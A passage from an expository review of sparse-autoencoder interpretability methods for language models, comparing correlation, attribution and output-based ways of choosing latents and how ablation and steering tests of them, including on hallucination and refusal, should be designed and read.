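| Model | Attribution as a share of probe slope (median) | Ablation sign correct, attribution | Ablation sign correct, probe | Average error, attribution | Average error, probe |
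|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.329 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.216 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.196 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.308 |

The first column of figures compares the effects that the probe and the attribution predict for a steering edit of one unit. The probe's prediction was typically 20 to 35 times larger. Noise in the slopes doesn't explain a gap this large. When Guo and colleagues simulated slopes that differed from the attributions only by sampling error, the median ratio of the attribution's prediction to the probe's was between 7% and 23%, and all 20,000 simulations gave a higher ratio than the real data. The evidence for individual latents is weaker, since the gap was statistically significant for only 227 of the 756 combinations of latent and task.

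The remaining columns compare the predictions with the actual effects of zeroing one latent at a time. Guo and colleagues' probe got the sign right only 17 to 35% of the time, mostly because it often predicted zero, which they counted as a wrong sign, and not because it predicted the opposite effect. The probe uses only the last token, so it predicts no effect for the many latents that fire only on earlier tokens.

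Guo and colleagues also fitted probes to each latent's average over all tokens in the prompt, which is closer to how researchers pool activations over a span. These probes predicted zero for at most 2% of latents, but their predictions for ablation still didn't match the attributions. They overstated the attribution by a typical factor of 3 to 18, and disagreed with it in sign for 34 to 54% of latents in GPT-2 and the two Gemma models and about 16% in Llama. This comparison used the attribution rather than the measured effect of each ablation.

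In the Gemma models, attribution predicted the direction of an effect better than its size. The correlation between predicted and measured ablation effects within a task averaged 0.94 in GPT-2 and 0.97 in Llama, but 0.60 in the smaller Gemma model and 0.57 in the larger one.

Attribution predicted the effects of small steering edits almost exactly when Guo and colleagues tested it on the latents with the steepest slopes. They steered by a quarter of each score's standard deviation. Attribution gave the correct sign in all 380 cases, and the median ratio of measured to predicted effect was between 1.000 and 1.001. This mainly confirms that they computed the gradient correctly, because a gradient is by definition the response to a very small change. The edits typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%. The more useful finding is that the slopes used to choose these latents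 overstated their effects by a factor of roughly 130 to 400.

The approximation fails at larger steps. When steering by a latent's maximum activation, the effect differed from the attribution by more than half for 4 to 24% of the latents selected with FDFI. At five times that amount, the share rose to 65 to 74%. Attribution can therefore be a poor guide to strong steering, and researchers have to measure the effect at the strength they will use.

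### Attribution as a selection score

If attribution predicts effects better than correlation does, a researcher could rank latents by attribution instead. Guo and colleagues give an example in which Gemma-2-9B assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Zeroing the latent that FDFI ranked first for this task raised the probability to 0.353. Zeroing the latent it ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403, even though this edit was only a quarter as large. The example is not evidence that attribution predicts effects better, because they chose it using a rule that required attribution to beat FDFI.

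A broader test covered 28 combinations of model and task, each with at least two candidate latents. Guo and colleagues counted how often each ranking put the latent with the largest steering effect per unit of change first:

| Step size | Attribution | Probe slope | FDFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation of the latent's score | 28 | 2 | 4 |
| The latent's maximum activation | 16 | 1 | 3 |
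| Five times the maximum activation | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Choosing at random would succeed about 3.3 times. The attributions came from the same prompts as the steering effects, so this comparison favours attribution.

They also compared the methods on held-out prompts, which had played no part in computing the attributions. They chose sets of up to ten latents by each method, zeroed each set, and measured the average absolute change in the answer's log-probability. The attribution sets had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation, rank test or probe slope in all 28 combinations, and larger effects than sets chosen by difference in class means in 24. They had larger effects than the FDFI sets in 23, but smaller effects on average in Gemma-2-2B, and the interval for the overall difference, −0.18 to 1.44, includes zero. The results therefore don't show that attribution is better than FDFI.

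This test's design also gives attribution an advantage over the simpler scores. Guo and colleagues chose the attribution set to maximise the size of its summed effect, which favours latents that push the answer's probability in the same direction. A ranking by absolute correlation can mix latents that raise this probability with latents that lower it, so their effects partly cancel. Zeroing a latent may also make the right answer less likely either because the latent carries the relevant fact or because the edit disrupts the sentence, so a large effect is not necessarily useful.

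To use attribution for hallucination, a researcher has to choose an output that the model computes, as Guo and colleagues' formula for the gap assumes. An annotator's verdict can't be used because it has no gradient with respect to the activations. For the invented botanist Edith Varnholme, a suitable output might be the log-probability of "Leiden" minus that of "Ghent", where she actually studied. The attribution would then estimate whether a small change to a latent makes "Ghent" more likely relative to "Leiden". It wouldn't show whether the same change reduces invention in general.

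The size of a latent's attribution does not identify the mechanism behind an answer. Suppose two latents have activations $x_1$ and $x_2$, both equal to 1, and the output is $x_1 + x_2$ capped at 1. The gradient is zero, and ablating either activation alone changes nothing, because the other is enough to reach the cap. Ablating both lowers the output from 1 to 0. Testing each activation separately would miss this dependence on the pair. Guo and colleagues therefore leave open whether any latent is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour.

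### Input scores and output scores

Researchers can look for latents that affect the output with less compute than attribution takes. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) proposed two scores, one for how closely a latent matches the text it fires on and one for how strongly it promotes particular tokens. Both start with the logit lens, which multiplies a latent's decoder direction by the model's output weights to find the 20 tokens that the direction promotes most.

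The input score takes up to 100 sentences on which the latent fires strongly, finds the token with the highest activation in each, and gives the fraction of these tokens that appear among the 20. For the output score, Arad and colleagues strongly amplify the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and look at the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens. If that token has rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of $N$ tokens, they compute

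$$\Big(1-\frac{r}{N}\Big)\,p$$

and subtract the value without amplification. When the token ranks near the top, the score is close to its probability.

A latent's input and output scores can differ greatly. One latent in layer 8 fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. Amplifying it strongly made the model write "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". Another, in layer 22, has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. It promotes forms of the word "hair", and moderate steering produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

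Arad and colleagues sampled 100 latents from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in the layers between. Few latents scored highly on both. Ranking latents by their correlation with labels takes into account only when they fire, so it could easily select a latent with little direct effect on the next token, especially in an early layer.

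A latent with a low output score may still have an effect, because the score only detects latents that directly promote a recognisable set of tokens. An early latent could change how later layers process a name, or make the model refuse a question, without promoting any of the 20 tokens on a neutral prompt.

Within its scope, the output score helps to choose latents for steering. Without filtering, steered texts of up to 20 tokens contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 of the tokens the latent favours. Keeping only latents with an output score above 0.9 raised this average to between 1.1 and 1.4, while removing the same number of latents at random made little difference. The filter also helped among late layers alone, so its benefit doesn't come only from favouring late layers. But the test is somewhat circular, because the output score and the measure of success use the same 20 tokens.

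AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges steered text on a scale from 0 to 2, provides a more independent test. Arad and colleagues report that filtering makes SAE steering two to three times better. That figure matches a comparison with the SAE scores in the original AxBench paper, which were 0.191 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and 0.140 at layer 31. But Arad and colleagues' own unfiltered latents scored 0.293 and 0.387 at those layers. Filtering raised these scores to 0.546 and 0.470, gains of 86% and 21%. The rest of the improvement must come from other differences between the two experiments. Asking the model in the prompt to include the concept scored about 1.07.

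### Choosing latents by token confidence

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, dropped the list of favoured tokens and measured how much amplifying a latent changes the model's next-token probabilities. Their measure, token confidence, is

$$C_k = -\frac1k\sum_{j\in \text{top }k}\log p_j$$

where the sum covers the $k$ most probable tokens. They compute $C_k$ with and without the latent amplified and select latents for which it changes most. Across three models, latents chosen this way had steering scores 52.5% higher on average than latents chosen by Arad and colleagues' output score.

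The measure's name is slightly misleading because Wang and colleagues treat a fall in $C_k$ as a rise in confidence, but when $k$ is greater than 1, $C_k$ can also rise as the model becomes more certain. For example, if the top two probabilities go from 0.5 and 0.25 to 0.9 and 0.05, $C_2$ rises from 1.04 to 1.55. This matters little for selection, since Wang and colleagues draw candidates from both ends of the range. The measure also doesn't distinguish a change towards the intended concept from a change towards nonsense, so the researcher still has to check the resulting text. The steering scores in their comparison do account for relevance and fluency.

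Wang and colleagues also asked whether SAEs with more interpretable latents are better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs and scored interpretability by how well a language model could predict which texts activate a latent from a description of it. The rank correlation between interpretability and steering performance was 0.30. If there were no ties, the more interpretable of two SAEs would also be better for steering about 65% of the time. After they selected latents by token confidence, the correlation was about zero.

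These correlations compare whole SAEs, so they don't show whether the more interpretable latents within one SAE steer better. But they give little support for choosing steering latents based on how well people can describe when those latents fire.

### A toy model whose true features are known

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* tests SAEs on a toy network that compresses 32 input features, most of them zero at any time, into eight activations and reconstructs the features from those. The network learned to represent the 22 most important features and dropped the other ten. The study trained SAEs with 128 latents on the eight activations and matched each feature to the latent with the most similar decoder direction. A match counted as a recovery if the absolute cosine similarity was at least 0.90.

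The audit tested each match by presenting the feature alone, setting the matched latent to zero, and measuring the drop in the feature's reconstructed value. The specificity score is this drop divided by the average change in the other features. A score near 1 means zeroing the latent changed the feature about as much as it changed the others on average.

| | Well-trained SAE | Degraded SAE |
|---|---|---|
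| Features recovered, of 22 | 22 | 18 |
| Recovered features whose latent never fired | 2 (9%) | 3 (17%) |
| Median ablation specificity | 134 | 68 |

The table gives the results of a second run with stricter controls on randomness. According to the paper's abstract, up to 77% of recovered features had no effect when ablated. That figure comes from the first run and refers to 17 of 22 matches in the degraded SAE, most of which were below the similarity threshold. In the second run, most recovered features did have a latent with a specific effect.

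Both failures in the well-trained SAE were close matches, with a cosine similarity above 0.999. They occurred because the network had stored some features, such as features 1 and 8, in pairs that point in opposite directions. The SAE learned a single latent for the axis these two features share, and its encoder passes only positive values. The latent fired every time feature 1 was present and never when feature 8 was, so ablating it had no effect on feature 8.

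The same latent steered feature 8 very effectively. Moving the activation opposite to the latent's decoder direction raised the feature's output with a specificity of 310. Ranking latents by when they fire would have missed this one if feature 8 had been the target.

These rates come from one toy network and one training run of each SAE, and the tests presented features one at a time. The audit also tried the method on a published GPT-2 SAE, using 83 concepts defined by short sets of prompts. GPT-2 has no known true features, so the audit used the difference in average activation between prompts with and without each concept as the target direction, and lowered the similarity threshold to 0.5. Seven of the 83 concepts had a match, and one of the matched latents never fired on its concept's prompts. The median ablation specificity was 1.6, with an interval from 0.05 to 5.3, so the typical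 matched latent may have affected its own concept no more than other concepts.

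## What happens when selected latents are ablated or steered

Ablating or steering some latents chosen using labels changes what a model does. The best-known examples are two latents that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma 2, one for names the model can recall facts about and one for names it can't. Results with other models and tasks are mixed, and some edits that seemed to work had a different effect from the one the label suggested.

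### Steering the latents for known and unknown names

Ferrando and colleagues chose both latents on the base version of Gemma 2, using the worst-case rule described earlier. They then steered the chat version, whose developers had trained it to decline some questions it can't answer. They tested it on 100 questions about unknown names, adding a multiple of a latent's decoder direction at the last token of the name and at the tokens that end the user's message. They counted refusals by searching the replies for stock phrases, such as a statement that the model lacks access to some information.

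Adding the unknown-name direction made the 2-billion-parameter model refuse almost all questions, whether they were about players, films, songs or cities. Adding the known-name direction lowered the refusal rate slightly. In one example, the unedited model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist, but invented an answer when steered with the known-name direction. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama-3.1-8B.

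As a control, they steered with ten random latents in the same layer and at the same strength. They also tested whether the model needs the unknown-name direction $\mathbf{d}$ in order to refuse. For this they edited every weight matrix $W$ that writes to the activation vector:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - W\,\mathbf{d}^{\top}\mathbf{d}$$

where $\mathbf{d}$ is a row vector of length 1. After this edit, no part of the model can write anything along $\mathbf{d}$. The edited model refused much less often.

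The unknown-name latent's effect also has a plausible mechanism. When Gemma answers a question about a name, some of its attention heads copy facts from the last token of the name to the end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. Ferrando and colleagues found that the latent reduces these heads' attention to the name, so fewer facts get through.

However, the steering was very strong. The added vector was about twice as long as the activation vector, so if the two were perpendicular, the added vector would make up 80% of the squared length of their sum. Searching for stock phrases also doesn't show whether the remaining answers are right. The unknown-name latent could make the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player too, so the experiment shows that steering can control refusal, but not that it improves calibration, which would mean refusing only when the model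 doesn't know the answer.

In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino tested calibration directly in a larger reasoning model, Qwen3.6-27B. The best single latent separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.887 for a linear probe. Vicentino calls the two statistically indistinguishable, but the latent's 95% interval runs from 0.731 to 0.898, about the width expected from 50 names per class. A test of that size could easily miss a real difference of several points.

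Steering with this latent had no effect on refusal calibration. Ablating 200 latents together, about 0.3% of the SAE, had a large effect, 4 to 8 standard deviations beyond that of random sets of 200. Then Vicentino had Claude judge whether the answers were correct:

| Answers about known names | Before ablation | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8% | 0% |
| Incorrect | 62% | 77% |
| Refusals and anything else | 30% | 23% |

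The ablation made the model answer slightly more often and never correctly. The first column is also odd, because a model should correctly answer more than 8% of questions about names it knows. Either the questions were very hard or the "known" label was poor. In both cases, there was little correct knowledge for a good edit to preserve. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how to judge an edit than about whether Qwen has a usable latent for unknown names. It doesn't contradict the Gemma result, since the models, SAEs and measures of success all differed.

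### Correlation as a shortlist

CorrSteer, a method by Cho and colleagues, uses correlation to choose candidate latents for steering. It records each latent's activation while the model writes its answers and correlates that activation with whether the answers succeed. It selects the latent with the highest positive correlation in each layer except the first, and sets the steering strength to that latent's average activation over successful answers. One version then tests steering with these latents on validation data and keeps only those that improve on the unsteered model.

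The project page gives the number of latents that survived this filter. Each count is out of one candidate per layer:

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests (HarmBench) | 27 of 31 (87%) | – |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 24 of 31 (77%) | – |
| Social-bias questions with a clear answer (BBQ) | 17 of 31 (55%) | 7 of 25 (28%) |
| Social-bias questions without enough information (BBQ) | 14 of 31 (45%) | 7 of 25 (28%) |
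| Harder exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 5 of 31 (16%) | – |

On three of the five tasks, roughly half or more of the top-correlated latents failed in at least one model. Passing is only weak evidence for an individual latent, because an edit that changes answers at random will raise the validation score nearly half the time.

The HarmBench count is especially doubtful. Cho and colleagues used 108 prompts for selection, and their standard split of 27% for training and 3% for validation would leave only 12 prompts for the filter. Llama refused 0.71% of harmful requests before steering, and steering with its most correlated latent lowered this to 0.36%. It seems unlikely that 27 latents each raised the refusal rate on those 12 prompts, so the filter may also have kept latents that made no difference.

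Scores on the test data are better evidence. On the bias questions that lacked enough information, Gemma's accuracy was 59.5% unsteered, 62.1% when steered with every layer's top latent (the unfiltered set) and 66.0% with the filtered set. Filtering prevented some harm on mathematical word problems, where the unfiltered set lowered average accuracy from 54.4% to 40.3%, with very large variation between runs, and the filtered set scored 53.1%. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, accuracy stayed between 3.7% and 3.8% whichever latents were used. Cho and colleagues conclude that the method helps a model follow the demands of a task but doesn't give it new facts.

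An improved score doesn't confirm what a latent represents. For the bias questions that don't give enough information, Gemma's most correlated latent has the description "phrases related to scientific research and findings". Steering with this latent alone raised accuracy to 62.4%, and no correct answer became wrong. The correct answer to all of these questions is that it can't be determined from the text, so anything that pushes the model towards that answer can only improve the score.

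### Latents for topics steer well

The most favourable evidence for choosing latents by label comes from *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), a reply to the AxBench benchmark, on which SAEs had done worse than simple baselines. Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that the descriptions attached to the latents were partly to blame. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball", instead of descriptions written by a language model. They matched latents to tags with a version of F1 that doesn't depend on how common a tag is, and kept the 50 best pairs.

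They then steered Gemma-2-9B at 20 different strengths while it followed ordinary instructions. A language model rated each reply for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the topic. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a reply that includes the topic but gets zero for fluency scores zero overall. On several of the Stack Exchange sites, the selected latents came close to the benchmark's result for low-rank adapters trained for the purpose. Asking for the topic in the prompt still worked better.

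Jørgensen and Hansen had also required a minimum output score, which Arad and colleagues use to predict a latent's steering effect. Dropping this requirement made little difference, so matching latents to labels was enough to find ones that steer. They had tuned some of the selection settings using steering results in layer 32, so the selection wasn't purely observational. They kept layer 17 out of the tuning as a check, and report a general improvement across the two layers. Part of the gain probably comes from the tags being simpler than the old descriptions, since prompting also scored higher with the tags.

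This success may not extend to hallucination. A latent that fires on text about baseball can easily promote words about baseball, so its effect matches its input. False statements have no vocabulary of their own, so a latent that predicts them may promote names, dates or expressions of doubt.

### Whether the model needs the latent

Steering shows at most that a change along a direction is enough to alter the behaviour. Testing whether the model normally uses that direction requires removing it. Removing a direction can leave a behaviour almost intact, even if the direction can be used to detect and steer that behaviour.

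Suppose a behaviour depends on an activation's component along $\mathbf{c}$, while a confound that usually accompanies it lies along a perpendicular direction $\mathbf{u}$. Labels might lead a researcher to the mixture

$$\mathbf{d} = 0.28\,\mathbf{c} + 0.96\,\mathbf{u}$$

This direction detects the behaviour well as long as the confound accompanies it. Adding $10\,\mathbf{d}$ shifts the activation by 2.8 along $\mathbf{c}$, which may well change the output. But if an activation is 1 along $\mathbf{c}$ and 0 along $\mathbf{u}$, removing its component along $\mathbf{d}$ only shrinks the part along $\mathbf{c}$ from 1 to $1 - 0.28^2$, or 0.92. By contrast, editing the unknown-name direction out of Gemma's weights greatly reduced refusals.

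Removal is harder to interpret when the researcher has picked a few units from a large correlated group. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) re-examined an earlier claim that a few individual neurons both predict hallucination and help to cause it. They had Gemma 3 4B answer each question ten times and used only questions on which it was right every time or wrong every time. An L1-penalised classifier trained on 348,160 neurons selected nine for trivia questions and separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.811. They repeated the procedure with MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the model, and biomedical questions. They then set the selected neurons to zero or doubled their activations, and measured the model's accuracy:

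| Model and questions | Unedited | Set to zero | Doubled | Random neurons in the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, trivia | 49.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma 4B, biomedical | 48.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

Cavus and colleagues interpret this as a causal effect beyond the random baseline. However, their significance tests compare zeroing the selected neurons with leaving the model unedited, not with editing random neurons. On trivia, editing random neurons produced a drop more than half as large. In MedGemma, it changed accuracy by 1.8 points, twice as much as zeroing the selected neurons did. Accuracy also moved in the wrong direction, since suppressing neurons that cause hallucination should raise it. Slight damage to the model would explain these results at least as well as a causal effect specific to the selected neurons.

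Their other finding is more convincing. Of 22 neurons selected across three sets of questions, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the classifier left out. When they resampled the trivia data, the selections overlapped about as much as two sets of ten neurons that share six. With an L2 penalty, which spreads weight over correlated neurons, at most a quarter of the selected neurons ranked near the top. The selected neurons therefore seem to represent a larger group, and zeroing them leaves the rest of the group active.

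The word "causal" sometimes appears without any intervention on the model. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, score each latent in Gemma-2-9B by

$$C_i = f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\cdot(\mathbf{u}_{\text{wrong}} - \mathbf{u}_{\text{correct}})$$

where the two vectors $\mathbf{u}$ are the model's output weights for the wrong and the correct token. A positive score means that the latent's decoder direction favours the wrong token. A classifier using the 100 highest-scoring latents detected hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.93 on the dataset it was trained on and 0.80 on trivia questions.

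Chen and colleagues describe these latents as "mechanistically responsible" for errors, but their evidence is the scores and the classifier's accuracy. Their "ablation studies" remove stages of the detection method, not latents from the model, and they mention manipulating the latents as a promising direction. The score covers only the direct path from a latent to the output. A latent in layer 23 has 18 layers after it, any of which could cancel or reverse its contribution.

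### What a fair test needs

The comparison with random latents is fair only if the edits are equally large. For steering, researchers can ensure this by using the same layer and strength, as Ferrando and colleagues did, provided all decoder directions have the same length. Ablation is harder because most latents are inactive at any given token. If an SAE has 65,536 latents and 100 are active at each token, a random set of 200 will contain an average of 0.3 active ones. Ablating such a set usually does nothing, so almost any set of active latents will seem important by comparison. The controls should therefore activate about as often as the selected latents on the same prompts, and with similar strength.

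The comparison also requires enough random controls. If a selected latent has a larger effect than all of ten controls, its rank-based p-value is 1/11, or about 0.09. With 19 controls, the p-value can be as low as 0.05.

Controls can also damage the model too much. In CorrSteer's control experiments, steering with random latents lowered accuracy on the exam questions to 6.29%, and selecting latents with shuffled labels lowered it to 6.24%. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the model must mostly have stopped giving valid answers. Cho and colleagues take the low scores as confirmation that their selected latents capture something real, but a set of latents can beat these controls simply by leaving the model intact.

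Testing several strengths shows where the useful range ends. Cho and colleagues did this for refusals in Gemma-2-2B:

| Steering strength | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Exam accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 2.4% | 52.2% |
| Half the default | 54.6% | 9.5% | 52.3% |
| Default | 60.4% | 21.9% | 52.0% |
| 1.5 times the default | 60.4% | 36.7% | 51.4% |
| Twice the default | 7.5% | 6.5% | 49.9% |

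Someone who tested only the highest strength would conclude that these latents suppress refusal. The table also contradicts the project page's claim that the gains come from distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. At the default strength, refusals rose by 14 percentage points for harmful requests and by more than 19 for harmless ones. Cho and colleagues acknowledge in their paper that the gain mainly reflects a greater tendency to refuse.

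A researcher should also steer the latent in both directions. At moderate strengths, raising and lowering a latent that controls a behaviour should usually have opposite effects. If steering just damages the model, accuracy tends to fall either way, as happened with the hallucination neurons. Testing both directions can also correct a wrong assumption about which way the latent affects the behaviour. In Xiong and colleagues' experiment, raising latent 22790 made the answers more cautious, although the latent predicts hallucination.

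Counting refusals isn't enough to judge the result. Consider two hypothetical edits, each tested on 100 questions that the model can usually answer and 100 that it usually can't:

| | Known: right / wrong / refused | Unknown: right / wrong / refused | Total refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 70 / 20 / 10 | 5 / 65 / 30 | 40 |
| Edit A | 45 / 10 / 45 | 2 / 43 / 55 | 100 |
| Edit B | 69 / 16 / 15 | 3 / 12 / 85 | 100 |

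Both edits raise refusals from 40 to 100. Edit A mostly makes the model more reluctant to answer, and the model loses 25 correct answers about things it knows. Edit B removes 53 wrong answers about things the model doesn't know and three correct answers overall. Distinguishing the edits requires grading answers for correctness, separately for questions about things the model knows and things it doesn't.

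Finally, the test should use prompts that were not used to choose the steering strength. Choosing the best of 20 strengths on 20 prompts and reporting its score on those same prompts introduces the same selection bias that inflates the top-ranked latent's correlation. Jørgensen and Hansen avoided this by choosing each latent's strength on some instructions and scoring it on others.

Steering can have side effects on ordinary text unrelated to the target behaviour, so new prompts should include some. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) steered with 300 latents in each of four models and measured how consistently each edit changed the output across contexts and how many latents in a later layer it disturbed. Properties known before steering, such as how close a latent's decoder direction is to those of other latents, partly predicted both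 measures.

Duan then compared latents with good and bad predictions on fresh text, after matching the groups on expected effect size. In GPT-2, the latents with good predictions steered more consistently and disturbed fewer other latents. Pythia-70M showed a confirmed gain only in consistency, Llama-3.1-8B showed one only in the number of disturbed latents, and Gemma-2-2B showed a partial benefit. The most informative properties also differed between models, so a rule for finding clean latents in one model may fail in another.

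### Why a null result is weak evidence too

If ablating or steering a latent changes nothing, the latent may still be part of the mechanism. It may be redundant, as in the earlier example of two latents that are each enough on their own. Even if the model adds up the contributions of ten latents that carry the same information, zeroing one removes only a tenth of the signal. Later layers may also compensate for what is missing. Ablating the whole group of latents addresses this, but a larger edit can do more damage, as in Vicentino's experiment with 200 latents.

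The part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, called the SAE error, can also sustain the behaviour. An edit that keeps this error, like the one Jørgensen and Hansen use, keeps any information about the concept that the error contains. If the latent carries 60% of the signal and the error carries 40%, ablating the latent completely still leaves the 40%. Omitting the error would remove that too, along with everything else the SAE missed, and could disrupt the model for unrelated reasons.

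The edit may also be in the wrong place. Suppose a model copies facts from the last token of a name to the end of the prompt by layer 20. Changing a latent at the name in layer 25 will then have little effect on the first word of the answer, although the same change in layer 10 might have prevented that answer. If the unknown-name latent is inactive on a question about Michael Jordan, we would learn nothing from ablating it there.

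Small tests also miss real effects. With 100 prompts for the edited model, a different 100 for the unedited one, and refusal rates near 50%, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. A true change of 14 points would reach statistical significance only about half the time. Using the same prompts for both versions usually makes the comparison more precise. The result also depends on which outcome is measured, as the two outputs of the neutrino model showed, and an edit cannot reduce refusals if the unedited model never refuses.

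A null result is more informative if the same experiment includes an edit that works. For example, a researcher could steer with a direction already known to cause refusal, using the same layer, tokens and judge. If that direction changes the answers and the selected latent doesn't, a faulty setup is a less likely explanation. The researcher should also report the range of effects that the data rule out, such as any change in wrong answers of 3 points or more. Reporting only "no significant effect" is less useful because the test may have used just ten prompts.

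### Detectors without a causal effect

A latent that predicts the label can be useful for monitoring even if changing it has no effect. The neurons selected in MedGemma separated correct from incorrect biomedical answers with an AUROC of 0.955, but zeroing them changed accuracy by less than one point.

The correlation has to hold where the detector is used. The score of the classifier in *HalluSAE* fell from 0.93 to 0.80 when Chen and colleagues moved it to trivia questions, so it remained useful but would need a new threshold and new estimates of its error rates. Even a latent that causally influences the model may not keep its correlation with the label. For example, a latent that makes a model refuse could stop predicting wrong answers if the developers retrain the model to refuse for other reasons.

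Even if the correlation is stable, the share of warnings that are false depends on how common errors are. Obeso and colleagues' linear probe caught 65% of invented details and flagged 10% of supported ones. If half of all details are invented, 87% of its warnings will be right. If only 5% are invented, 25% will be right, although the probe's AUROC is the same. Whoever runs the detector therefore needs to check it on newly labelled samples from its actual use, and to repeat the check after any change to the model or its users.
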